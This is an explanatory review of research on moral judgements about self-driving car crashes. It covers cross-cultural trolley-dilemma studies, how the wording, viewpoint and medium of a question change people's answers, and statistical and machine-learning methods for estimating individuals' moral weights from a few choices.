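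*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) reports a small experiment that asked English and Chinese participants how many people out of 100 would find a sacrifice acceptable, and then how likely they were to make it themselves. Both groups were less willing to act than their estimates of other people's approval would suggest. This gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less willing to flip the switch. Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese participants gave more weight to what others would think. That is possible, but people who refuse even though they expect others to approve may equally be guided by something other than reputation.

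### A replication in 45 countries

Volunteers who enjoy moral puzzles supplied the data for the 42 countries. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) instead used 27,502 participants in 45 countries, recruited by a large network of laboratories. Participants rated sacrifices on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The study tested whether two things that make Footbridge repellent to Americans, the use of physical force and the use of a death as a means, have the same effect elsewhere.

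Physical force lowered the ratings by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones. In the West, force lowered them by about 1.2 points more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. It remained unclear whether the same is true in the East and the South.

The uncertainty came partly from strict rules about whose answers to use. Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis, most often because those participants already knew such dilemmas. That left 323 people in the East for the test of the combined effect, instead of the planned 1,800. When the researchers included everyone, they found the combined effect in the East too, in the trolley dilemma but not in a parallel story about a speedboat.

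The researchers had expected people in collectivistic countries to object more strongly to sacrifice, and to be more sensitive to force and intention. They found no evidence for the first prediction and no conclusive evidence for the second. These results are compatible with the Moral Machine's link between individualism and saving more lives, because its dilemmas involve a car that must hit somebody, not a choice about whether to push a man off a bridge. But they make collectivism look less promising as a general explanation of national differences.

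### Consequences, norms and the reluctance to act

Someone who refuses to flip the switch in a trolley dilemma may care little about the number of deaths, care a great deal about the norm against killing, or prefer not to intervene. We can't tell which from the refusal alone, because the option that saves more people also breaks the norm and requires action. The CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, separates these motives using four versions of each dilemma. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the research that uses this model.

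One dilemma has four versions, and in each the respondent runs a hospital where a foreign student has a contagious virus. In two versions, the respondent can give her a medicine that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her, which a moral norm forbids. In the other two, the respondent can take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment that will save her life. A moral norm requires this, but sending her home may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, so the benefits of acting exceed the costs in only one of the two.

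The model assumes that a respondent goes by the consequences with probability C. Failing that, the respondent follows the norm with probability N. If neither settles the matter, the respondent refuses to act with probability I, whatever the case. This gives, for three of the four versions,

P(act; forbidden, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act; forbidden, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

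P(act; required, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose people choose to act 44%, 14% and 49% of the time in these cases. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C = 0.30. Subtracting the second from the third gives (1 − C)N = 0.35, so N = 0.50, and the second line then gives I = 0.60. An ordinary trolley dilemma gives only the 44%, which many other combinations of C, N and I would also produce. In practice, researchers find the values that best fit all four versions together.

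Two studies have used the model to compare Americans with Japanese, and both found that the Japanese had a stronger general preference for inaction. Their other results conflict. The first study found the Japanese less sensitive to consequences and equally sensitive to norms, while the second found no reliable difference in sensitivity to consequences but found Americans more sensitive to norms. The second study also included Chinese students, who were no more reluctant to act than the Americans, so the preference for inaction may be specifically Japanese rather than generally Eastern. The first study's hypothesis was that the difference came from how closely people define themselves through their relationships, but its measurements did not support that.

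Japan ranked last among countries in the Moral Machine's measure of preference for saving more lives. Reluctance to act might also help to explain this, because a country would seem to care less about the number of lives saved if more of its visitors always let the car continue.

Studies using the model also find larger differences between individuals than the Moral Machine's demographic survey did. *Beyond Trolleyology* pools the available studies and reports a correlation of 0.50 between being a woman and sensitivity to norms, although the data are compatible with any value from 0.12 to 0.76. The significant correlations with basic personality traits ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 in size, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for politics. The Moral Machine did not measure personality, so its small demographic effects do not rule out stable differences linked to personality.

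### Missing people and translated questions

All these comparisons depend on who answered. Among participants in the 42-country study who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. None of the 42 countries is in Africa, and India is the only one in South Asia. Young, college-educated people with internet access may differ less from country to country than their compatriots do, in which case the data would understate the differences between cultures. One study found that indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several.

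Newer data on Hindi and Arabic speakers cover people's reasons as well as their choices. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), every language group rated virtue highly as a principle. Hindi and Arabic speakers also stressed rights, Spanish speakers collective well-being, and Russian speakers duty. A survey that records only which group a car should spare would miss these differences when people make the same choice for different reasons.

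Dilemmas can also confuse people even when they are translated faithfully. For the 42-country study, translators checked that the dilemmas kept their meaning by translating them back into the original language. Reading in a foreign language seems to have little effect by itself, since *Beyond Trolleyology* finds average effects close to zero on all three parts of the CNI model. But Bago and colleagues excluded 19% of Eastern participants for finding the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones, and they note that the speedboat story was originally written for Americans. A weaker effect in the East could therefore arise because the task was harder for participants there.

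The questions may also leave out what matters most in some cultures. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* says that in Confucian culture, a person's duties to others depend fundamentally on closeness and status. The Moral Machine varied status but showed only strangers. Its creators defended using only strangers by citing earlier research, but that research had only American respondents.

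### Risk in ordinary traffic

National differences seem smaller for questions about everyday driving. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight culturally diverse countries how a self-driving car should distribute risk among road users. The vast majority in every country preferred to weigh an accident's probability against its severity rather than simply make an accident as unlikely as possible, and the balance they chose hardly differed between countries. People in all eight countries gave cyclists no extra protection beyond what their greater vulnerability justified.

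Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily on how cars should manage risk than on whom cars should hit in a crash. Part of the contrast may come from the questions asked, because weighing probability against severity gives people less opportunity to favour the young or the rich, and the Moral Machine's clusters differ most on those preferences.

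## Do people answer differently when the question is put differently?

Visitors to the Moral Machine always judged a crash as outside observers, knew exactly who would die, and had to choose which of two groups to save. Researchers have since changed each of these conditions, and some of the changes affect people's answers more than their country does.

### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray suspected that the site had found preferences for sparing women or executives because it gave visitors no way to reject such distinctions. They questioned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about eight features, one at a time and as general policy. One question was whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children, or kill children to save elderly people. A randomly chosen 1,129 respondents had only these two options. The other 1,223 could also say that cars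 should treat the lives of both groups equally.

Respondents who had only two options answered much like visitors to the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them chose to save women rather than men. When respondents could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so for men and women, and about 80% did so for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was their most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

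The two groups came from the same population, so most people must be willing to give both answers, even though the answers seem to contradict each other. If 87.7% would save women when they have to choose, and 97.9% would choose equal treatment when they can, then at least 87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6% would do both. These people think a car should ignore gender, and their second choice is to save women.

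Awad and colleagues objected in a published reply that the wording favoured equality. The first two options mention killing and the third does not, although somebody dies in that case too. The third could just as accurately be described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this objection in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it.

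The reply also reported how visitors to the Moral Machine set the sliders in its optional survey, where the midpoint meant that both sides count equally. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or the law. The slider settings clearly differed from the choices only on social status, where visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to the midpoint. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed a bias that the same people would not want a car to act on.

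Both sets of data therefore suggest that people generally do not want cars to take gender or social status into account. The two sets still differ on age. The sliders may exaggerate the preference for the young, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices and the midpoint was not labelled as equal treatment. Bigman and Gray's first wording may understate that preference.

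A car that treats everyone equally still needs a way to choose whom to hit when it can't avoid a crash. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars they would allow on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. In the example of two adults and a child, that car would compare two lives with one and ignore their ages.

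An option to express no preference produces a different result. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) gave eight dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians to 406 people, who chose "no preference" in only 18.9% of their answers. One reason may be that the dilemmas varied only the number of people and the colour of the traffic light, features on which many of Bigman and Gray's respondents also took sides. "No preference" also means something different from equal treatment. Someone who insists that a car treat men and women alike has a strong preference, and so has no reason to choose "no preference".

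### Taking the place of the passenger or the pedestrian

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies, with more than 12,000 decisions about whether a car should kill its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. Most decisions came from only 128 people, who each made 84 in a Danish laboratory. The other six studies were online, and the first recruited 807 Americans. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In most of the studies, they had either five seconds to answer or much longer (30 seconds online and 60 in the laboratory). The table shows how often they chose to sacrifice the pedestrian in the first American study and in the Danish one.

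| Viewpoint | US, quick | US, slow | Denmark, quick | Denmark, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% | 54.9% | 57.9% |

The American and Danish figures are not directly comparable, because the American dilemma had one person on each side, while the Danish figures are averages over 28 dilemmas. In both countries, people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who imagined being the pedestrian. But self-interest does not fully explain their answers, since most of the Americans who imagined being the passenger still chose to let the passenger die.

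Participants with more time to answer chose to sacrifice the pedestrian more often from every viewpoint. Frank and colleagues think that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule against harming an innocent pedestrian, while people with time to reflect also consider how many lives are at stake. The most dramatic support comes from a dilemma with two passengers and one pedestrian. Among participants who took the pedestrian's viewpoint, 4.3% of those in a hurry chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 60.0% of those with time to think. But the six groups in that study averaged fewer than 50 people each.

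The online studies also have a selection problem. The researchers dropped people in the slow group who answered within seven seconds and people in the quick group who took longer, which removed a quarter of the participants in the first study. The remaining groups may have differed in temperament as well as in how long they took. In the laboratory, where the software enforced the limits and the researchers kept everyone, hurrying lowered the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 29%, compared with 56% in the first online study. The effect is probably real but smaller than the online estimates.

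Details of the drawings mattered about as much. In one study, Frank and colleagues moved the lone passenger from the front left seat to the back. Nobody was driving in either version, but participants in the passenger's place sacrificed the pedestrian 44.9% of the time instead of 18.4%. The researchers suspect that people hold whoever sits in the driver's usual seat responsible for the car. In another study, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed legally. The researchers noticed that the red light in the picture could have been meant for the car. After they redrew the picture with separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, jaywalking multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6.

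Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested whether people protect themselves less when more lives are at stake. In four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany, they set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, or one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers. A line under each picture reminded participants whose place they were taking. People in the passenger's place were more protective of the passenger than people in the pedestrian's place, even when ten lives were set against one. But in a panel of 365 adults, most of those in the passenger's place would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

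People might say this only to look unselfish, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment, with 1,380 people. All of them imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. A third of them said directly whether the car should sacrifice the five to save them, and 41.0% said that it should. The others saw the same statement together with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither of the statements, or with exactly one. The researchers did not know anyone's birthday, so no answer gave an individual away. But about 15.8% of Germans have birthdays in those two months, so if π is the share of people who would sacrifice the passengers,

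P(both or neither) = 0.158π + 0.842(1 − π)

If 57% of a group answered "both or neither", π would be about 40%. The experiment estimated π at 40.1%, almost the same as with the direct question. Embarrassment therefore does not explain why about 60% of people would have the car kill them to save five others. The method cannot detect people who sincerely overrate their altruism. People who approve of such a car also may not be willing to buy one.

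Tolmeijer and colleagues, by contrast, found that viewpoint made no significant difference. They suggest this is because still pictures involve people less than virtual reality does, but Mayer and colleagues found large differences with plain sketches. Another possible explanation is that viewpoint matters mainly when the danger is unmistakable. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual-reality study in which 184 people judged whether a car should veer towards two pedestrians or away from them, endangering its two occupants. An estimated 99% preferred to endanger the occupants when veering away meant hitting a parked van, but only 53% did when it meant going over a cliff. In the cliff scenario alone, people who watched from the passenger's seat were significantly more protective of the occupants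 than those who watched as pedestrians or observers.

### Choosing inside the scene

A picture leaves out the noise and speed of a real emergency, which can greatly change how people respond to the footbridge dilemma. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), an experiment with 62 people, 10% of those who read the dilemma said they would push the man off the bridge, but 63.3% of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed him. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers and list several similar gaps, although in one experiment the figures were much closer, at 31% and 43%. If choices about cars changed as much as they did in the 2016 experiment, almost all the survey data would be in doubt.

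Answers appear to change far less with how the dilemma is shown or how long people have to decide. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, had 85 people choose which of two people or animals a car should spare. Each person made 20 choices from the driver's seat in a realistic three-dimensional street and 20 from short text labels on a grey background. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds per choice, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. A second study, with 93 people, used only headsets and compared longer with very short time limits. Across all these versions, participants saved children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%.

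Participants in the second study valued elderly people more in the realistic street than in the text, and this was the street's clearest effect. It may have nothing to do with morality, since some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from other adults. Age made less difference to participants' choices when they had only 1.2 seconds in the street, or 1.6 with text. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people pressed the wrong button, misjudged someone's age or had no time to consider it. The comparison between headset and screen was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change in the effect of age, and most of the participants were students.

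People make mistakes when they have to decide very quickly. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 32 people drove in poor visibility and had two seconds to react. Only 62.5% avoided five pedestrians when the other path was empty, and the rest cannot have preferred to hit them.

Sütfeld and colleagues suggest why traffic dilemmas might be less sensitive to immersion. Experiencing the footbridge dilemma in virtual reality may change how strongly a person feels the conflict between the norm against killing and the number of lives saved. In most traffic dilemmas, people only compare potential victims, and someone who thinks a child should come before an adult can say so without being immersed in the scene.

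The medium may matter more in ordinary traffic than in dilemmas where someone must die. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to rate the conduct of human drivers on a ten-point scale. In one story, a parent taking a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. About half read the stories and the others watched them as video clips. Those who watched rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke them, while those who read rated the obedient drivers 1.37 points lower. A collision lowered the ratings by 1.97 points in the written version but made no significant difference in the video. The driver's good or bad character affected ratings in both versions, but over three times as much in the video.

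Cecchini and colleagues think that video draws attention to how a driver behaves, while text draws attention to the consequences. The reversal over traffic rules surprised them, and they could not explain it with confidence. Participants rated human drivers, so the results may not carry over to software. The results do suggest that the agreement between text and virtual reality holds for simple choices between victims rather than for moral judgements about driving in general.

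### When nobody knows what will happen

Respondents seem to use a different standard when outcomes are only probable, as they usually are for a real car. In *How should autonomous cars drive?* (2018), as summarised by Tolmeijer and colleagues, Meder and colleagues studied people's judgements when the probabilities of harm were known or unknown. Participants generally preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this gave the best expected result. Their preferences varied more when the probabilities were known.

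Suppose that braking in the lane has a 50% chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 30% chance of killing a different pedestrian. A rule that minimises expected deaths would make the car swerve, but someone who regards braking in the lane as the proper default would still want it to stay.

That seems to conflict with the Moral Machine, where visitors let the car stay on course only about 53% of the time. But the car's brakes had failed in the site's scenarios, so visitors could not choose a car that tried to stop. People may care more about braking than about whether the car stays in its lane. Tolmeijer and colleagues ruled out an emergency stop in their own scenarios because people might choose it whatever the circumstances.

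People respond to probabilities when they are given them. In four experiments with 681 participants in total, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) varied how likely the driver and the pedestrians were to be injured. Participants chose to save the pedestrians more often as the pedestrians' risk of injury rose, and sometimes did so even when the driver's risk was higher.

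The eight-country survey of everyday driving found that people care about more than minimizing the chance of an accident. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, had already found this in a representative German survey that used interactive pictures of traffic. Their respondents also accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users.

### What a survey designer should do

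A survey designer should first ask people whether a feature such as age ought to count, and include an equal-treatment option that makes clear somebody will still die. The designer should then ask whom to spare if the car must choose between two groups. A lawmaker deciding whether to ban the use of age needs the answer to the first question, and can't substitute the answer to the second. People who do not care and people who cannot decide also need separate options. A confidence rating helps too, because Kallioinen and colleagues found that observers choosing between children and a larger group of adults were among the least confident in their answers, which their choices alone did not show.

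People asked to answer as observers may not be neutral. In six online studies, Frank and colleagues found that observers answered much like passengers, perhaps because most of them often travelled by car. It is safer to assign viewpoints at random and report the results for each separately. Mayer and colleagues also recommend reminding people that they may be a passenger one day and a pedestrian the next. They cite an experiment in which people first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the people affected they would be, and were then more likely to save the greater number in another dilemma.

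Before collecting thousands of answers, the designer should check that respondents know whose light is red and can tell an elderly figure from a younger adult. Headsets are probably not worth their cost for simple choices between victims, but respondents need more than a second or two to answer. Questions meant to guide real driving should include probabilities and the option to brake. Asking some of them again weeks later would show whether people's answers change.

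No single way of asking the question will reveal what people really think, so a preference deserves more trust if it appears across several. People still preferred to save more lives when they could choose to treat everyone alike, when they judged from each of the three viewpoints, and when they were tested in virtual reality. The preference for sparing women disappeared when people could choose to treat everyone alike.

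## How can a person's weights be learned from a few answers?

Noothigattu and colleagues used data from Moral Machine voters who gave about 14 answers each. A scenario has more than 20 features that might matter, counting each kind of character separately, and 14 choices between A and B cannot determine that many weights. A voter who never sees a scenario with a homeless person reveals nothing about the weight they give to homeless people, and a voter who spares a female doctor over a man may care about women, doctors or both.

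Errors in individual estimates matter little for a population average, because they partly cancel over a million people. They matter more for a car that follows its owner's view, as Millar's argument about consent would require, and for a voting rule that depends on how each voter would rank the outcomes.

### Borrowing from other people

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of weights and supplements each person's answers with other people's. Its model starts with 24 numbers for each outcome, which are counts of the characters it would save and circumstances such as how many of them are crossing on red. A fixed table converts these into 18 broader features. A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", so an answer about her also provides information about every other woman on the site.

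From there the model works like the random-utility model described earlier, with a weighted sum of features as each outcome's score. What is new is an assumption about where a person's weights come from:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_i lists person i's 18 weights, and w_g lists the average weights in that person's group, such as a country. Σ_g describes how much each weight varies within the group and which weights tend to rise and fall together. A program estimates everyone's weights, the group's averages and Σ_g at the same time. Statisticians call such a model hierarchical, because it has one level for individuals and another for the group.

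Suppose that a group's average weight on sparing babies is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One member's own answers suggest a weight of 2.0, but she has given so few that this estimate has a variance of 0.75. The best combined estimate divides each number by its variance, so that the more precise one counts for more:

(1.0/0.25 + 2.0/0.75) / (1/0.25 + 1/0.75) = 1.25

The group average gets three times as much weight as her own estimate. If she gave four times as many answers, the variance of her own estimate would fall to about 0.19, and the combined estimate would rise to about 1.57. The pull towards the group average is called shrinkage, and it weakens as a person gives more answers.

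A person's answers about one feature can also change the estimated weight of a related feature. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infancy highly to value pregnancy highly too. If the two weights have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 within the group, a 0.25 increase in this woman's estimated weight for babies also raises her estimated weight for pregnant women by 0.20, even if she has never seen a dilemma involving a pregnant woman.

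Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for people with unusual views. After eight answers, someone who sincerely puts the elderly before children looks much like a typical person who misread a few pictures, so the model will move its estimate of her weights partway toward a typical person's.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They sampled groups of 4 to 128 visitors, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and used it to predict the other five. They did the same with three simpler models.

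| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everybody |
| Shared feature weights | 18 general features | One set for everybody |
| Separate individuals | 18 general features | Each person's own, ignoring everybody else |
| Hierarchical | 18 general features | Each person's own, informed by the group |

The difference between the two shared models shows the gain from using general features. The hierarchical model's advantage over the model with shared feature weights shows the gain from letting people differ, and its advantage over the model of separate individuals shows the gain from using other people's answers. As the groups grew, the hierarchical model kept improving, while the model of separate individuals, which doesn't use other people's answers, performed the same. None of the comparisons isolates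 the contribution of the links between related features, because only the hierarchical model has them.

Response times provide a separate check on the model, because it never used them. Among 1,727 American visitors, response times were longer for dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to one half. Kim and colleagues suggest using response times in future to make each of a few answers more informative, since a quick answer probably means a wide gap between the scores.

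### One group average or several moral types

The hierarchical model assumes that weights in a group follow a bell curve around one average. Suppose instead that half of the group has weights of about 2 on sparing the young and the other half about −2. The average is 0, which describes nobody, and the spread is so wide that the group data barely help to estimate a newcomer's weight. If her own answers suggest 1.2, again with a variance of 0.75, the hierarchical model estimates her weight at about 1.0. A model with two types, each with a variance of 0.25, would assign her to the first type with near certainty and estimate her weight at about 1.8.

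Models of this kind are called mixture models. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, built one for judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid first when there is not enough for everybody. It has eight lists of weights, one for each moral type. A small network, the gate, gives every participant a share in each type, and an option's score is

u = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g₈u₈ + a small correction

where g₁ to g₈ are the participant's shares, which add up to 1, and u₁ to u₈ are the scores that the eight types would give the option. Anybody can read the eight lists, which contain 120 numbers in all.

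Nobody knows the true moral types of real people, so Nowak tested the model on a synthetic population that he created with eight hidden types. He generated about 98 million usable choices from this population and checked whether the model could recover those types from the choices. On an index where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, the model scored 0.671.

The test favoured the model, which had eight lists of weights for a population with eight types. Nowak had also given the synthetic types different answering styles. The gate uses answering style, such as speed and the share of questions skipped, and background, such as country and language, but not the options a participant chose. In the Moral Machine data, by contrast, age, income, politics and similar traits did little to predict a person's choices. The result shows that the method can find such types if they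 exist, but it does not show that real people fall into types.

Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data. Before launch, the study had only 46 test sessions from 12 people. He expects the real study to produce several thousand comparisons per subgroup, far fewer than in the simulation. He has registered a hierarchical model to test the model against at that scale.

### Using a neural network to find what a simple model misses

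Both approaches assume the researcher already knows which features matter. A sum of weights also cannot represent a concern that arises only when certain features combine, such as excusing a child but not an adult for crossing on red. The Moral Machine has more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations of features, too many to test one by one and still keep the model understandable.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) searched for the missing features with a neural network, a program that learns its own combinations of the inputs. They used 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians and began with three simple models, each with one set of weights for everybody. The utilitarian model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side. The deontological model ignores who the characters are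 and applies only two penalties, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally. The hybrid model adds the other two models together and has 22 weights.

The neural network did worse than the simple models with little data but better than all of them with millions of decisions, so the simple models must have failed to capture some regularities in those decisions.

Looking up the dilemmas where the hybrid model was furthest from people's answers is an unreliable way to find these, because among so many dilemmas the largest errors are often flukes. In one case, the car could kill four humans by staying on course or a dog and three cats by swerving. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 visitors chose to kill the humans, while the hybrid model had predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of visitors did so, so the 99.4% figure is almost certainly an error in the data.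 The network, which learns from all the dilemmas together, predicted 16.8%.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. If the answers equal a true pattern plus random noise, a model's average squared error against them is its error against the true pattern plus the variance of the noise. With enough data, the network's predictions are closer to the true pattern than the raw answers are, so they are a better standard for judging the hybrid model. The researchers call this method scientific regret minimization because it corrects a model only for errors that it could have avoided.

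The largest gaps were in dilemmas where the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one, 19.5% of visitors chose to kill the human. The network predicted 22.0%, but the hybrid model predicted 63.7%. The hybrid model's penalties for swerving and jaywalking together outweighed the extra value it gave a human over an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans whenever one side is human and the other animal. There was a similar gap in dilemmas between young and old people.

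These were two of the six contrasts that the site's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the team added the other four. Three more rounds produced narrower contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of contrasts with the signal and the need to swerve. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted individual decisions in dilemmas not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy |
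|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Final readable model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final model predicts as well as the network, and a person can read all its weights. All the additions together gained only 1.2 percentage points over the hybrid, so a sum of character values and two penalties already captures most of what these models can predict.

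The last row is an upper limit for any model that does not know who is answering. It is slightly too high because it is calculated from the same answers that it predicts. Nearly all of the remaining 19.6% are answers from people who disagreed with the majority on a dilemma, and no list of features can correct these errors if everybody has the same weights. Doing better requires individual weights, which the hierarchical model could help estimate.

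Searching so much data can turn up patterns that are due to chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries in new experiments with about 2,000 people, registering their predictions in advance.

The first concerned criminals, for whom the rule favouring humans over animals had made predictions worse. When participants in the experiment chose between saving a person and saving a dog, they saved a criminal 11% to 28% less often than they saved an ordinary man, an old man or a homeless man. The difference was significant in all 18 comparisons.

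The second was an age of responsibility. If people simply added up the weights of those on each side, adding the same adult to both sides should change nothing. The added adult did make little difference when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal, but when the child was crossing illegally, it made people less willing to save the child's side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who does not know better, but not an adult who should. Three of the four differences they predicted were significant. They also found a significant difference in one of the eight comparisons where they had predicted none.

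The third discovery was that participants gave some pedestrians more benefit of the doubt than others when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, they saved that person at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost like a jaywalker. All eight predictions held.

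### Models that people can inspect and correct

Few people would want a car to favor women and athletes over everybody else. A model that predicts answers well will reproduce such biases, and an engineer can remove only the ones she finds. Finding them is easy in a list of weights but much harder in a neural network.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to look for biases inside it. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers, and it predicts 77% of answers to Moral Machine scenarios outside its training data. That is about as accurate as Agrawal and colleagues' final model, although the two teams used different selections of the data.

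Goel and colleagues measured how much the network's attention, which controls how it combines its inputs, varied with each kind of bias. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals appeared mainly in the second. They suggest that engineers could reduce an unwanted bias more precisely by weakening the part of the network responsible for it than by changing the training data.

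They have not shown that this would work. Their measure is a correlation, and a part of the network that varies with a bias need not cause it. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues identified 45 of 256 units in the second layer that seemed to compute which side had the higher moral score. When they switched these units off, the network's agreement with that score fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Guessing the more common answer every time would give 77.7%, so the rest of the network evidently accounted for most of the agreement above that level.

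Another option is to let respondents check the model themselves. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used everyday dilemmas instead of crashes. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many dilemmas and condense these into ten named dimensions, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. They then located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers that a second program uses to represent the meaning of a text. This describes a person's preferences with ten named weights instead of thousands of unnamed ones.

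In the experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices. With answers from the one third who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted choices outside the training data 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions did. The other participants also saw, after every choice, three statements about what it seemed to reveal about them. Half of them could keep or delete each statement, which improved predictions by a further 4.5 points. The other half could change each statement's strength on a five-step scale, which added 2.3 points. The corrections helped most when people had made only a few choices, and less as they made more.

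It is hard to judge in advance how much a correction should count. The settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues used during the experiment gave corrections too much influence. They obtained these gains by choosing better settings afterwards, using one group of participants to choose the settings and a separate group to test them.

When they ran the same experiment with films, keeping or deleting statements did not improve predictions at all, but participants still clearly preferred the corrected descriptions of their taste. So a car owner's approval of her moral profile does not show that it predicts what she would choose.

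### Choosing the next question

A program can use active learning to try to learn a person's weights from only a few answers. It uses the answers so far to pick the question that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights, rather than picking one at random.

Suppose a respondent's weight on an adult is 1.0, and her weight on a child is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. Asking whether to spare one child or five adults is nearly useless, because she would probably spare the adults in either case, with a probability of 0.97 if the child's weight is 1.5 and 0.92 if it is 2.5. Asking about one child or two adults is much more informative, because she would spare the child with a probability of 0.38 if the child's weight is 1.5 and 0.62 if it is 2.5. If she spares the child, the probability that the child's weight is 2.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Because people's answers are noisy,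 a single answer is weak evidence even when the question is well chosen.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested active learning on real people. The 193 participants compared policies for giving scarce intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients, described by outcomes such as life-years saved and survival in each age group. Each participant answered ten questions the program selected and ten random ones. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two without knowing which was which.

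Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the selected questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. Johnston and colleagues report this as an advantage of 21%, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155. The advantage is moderate, since about two in five of them still preferred the policy based on random questions.

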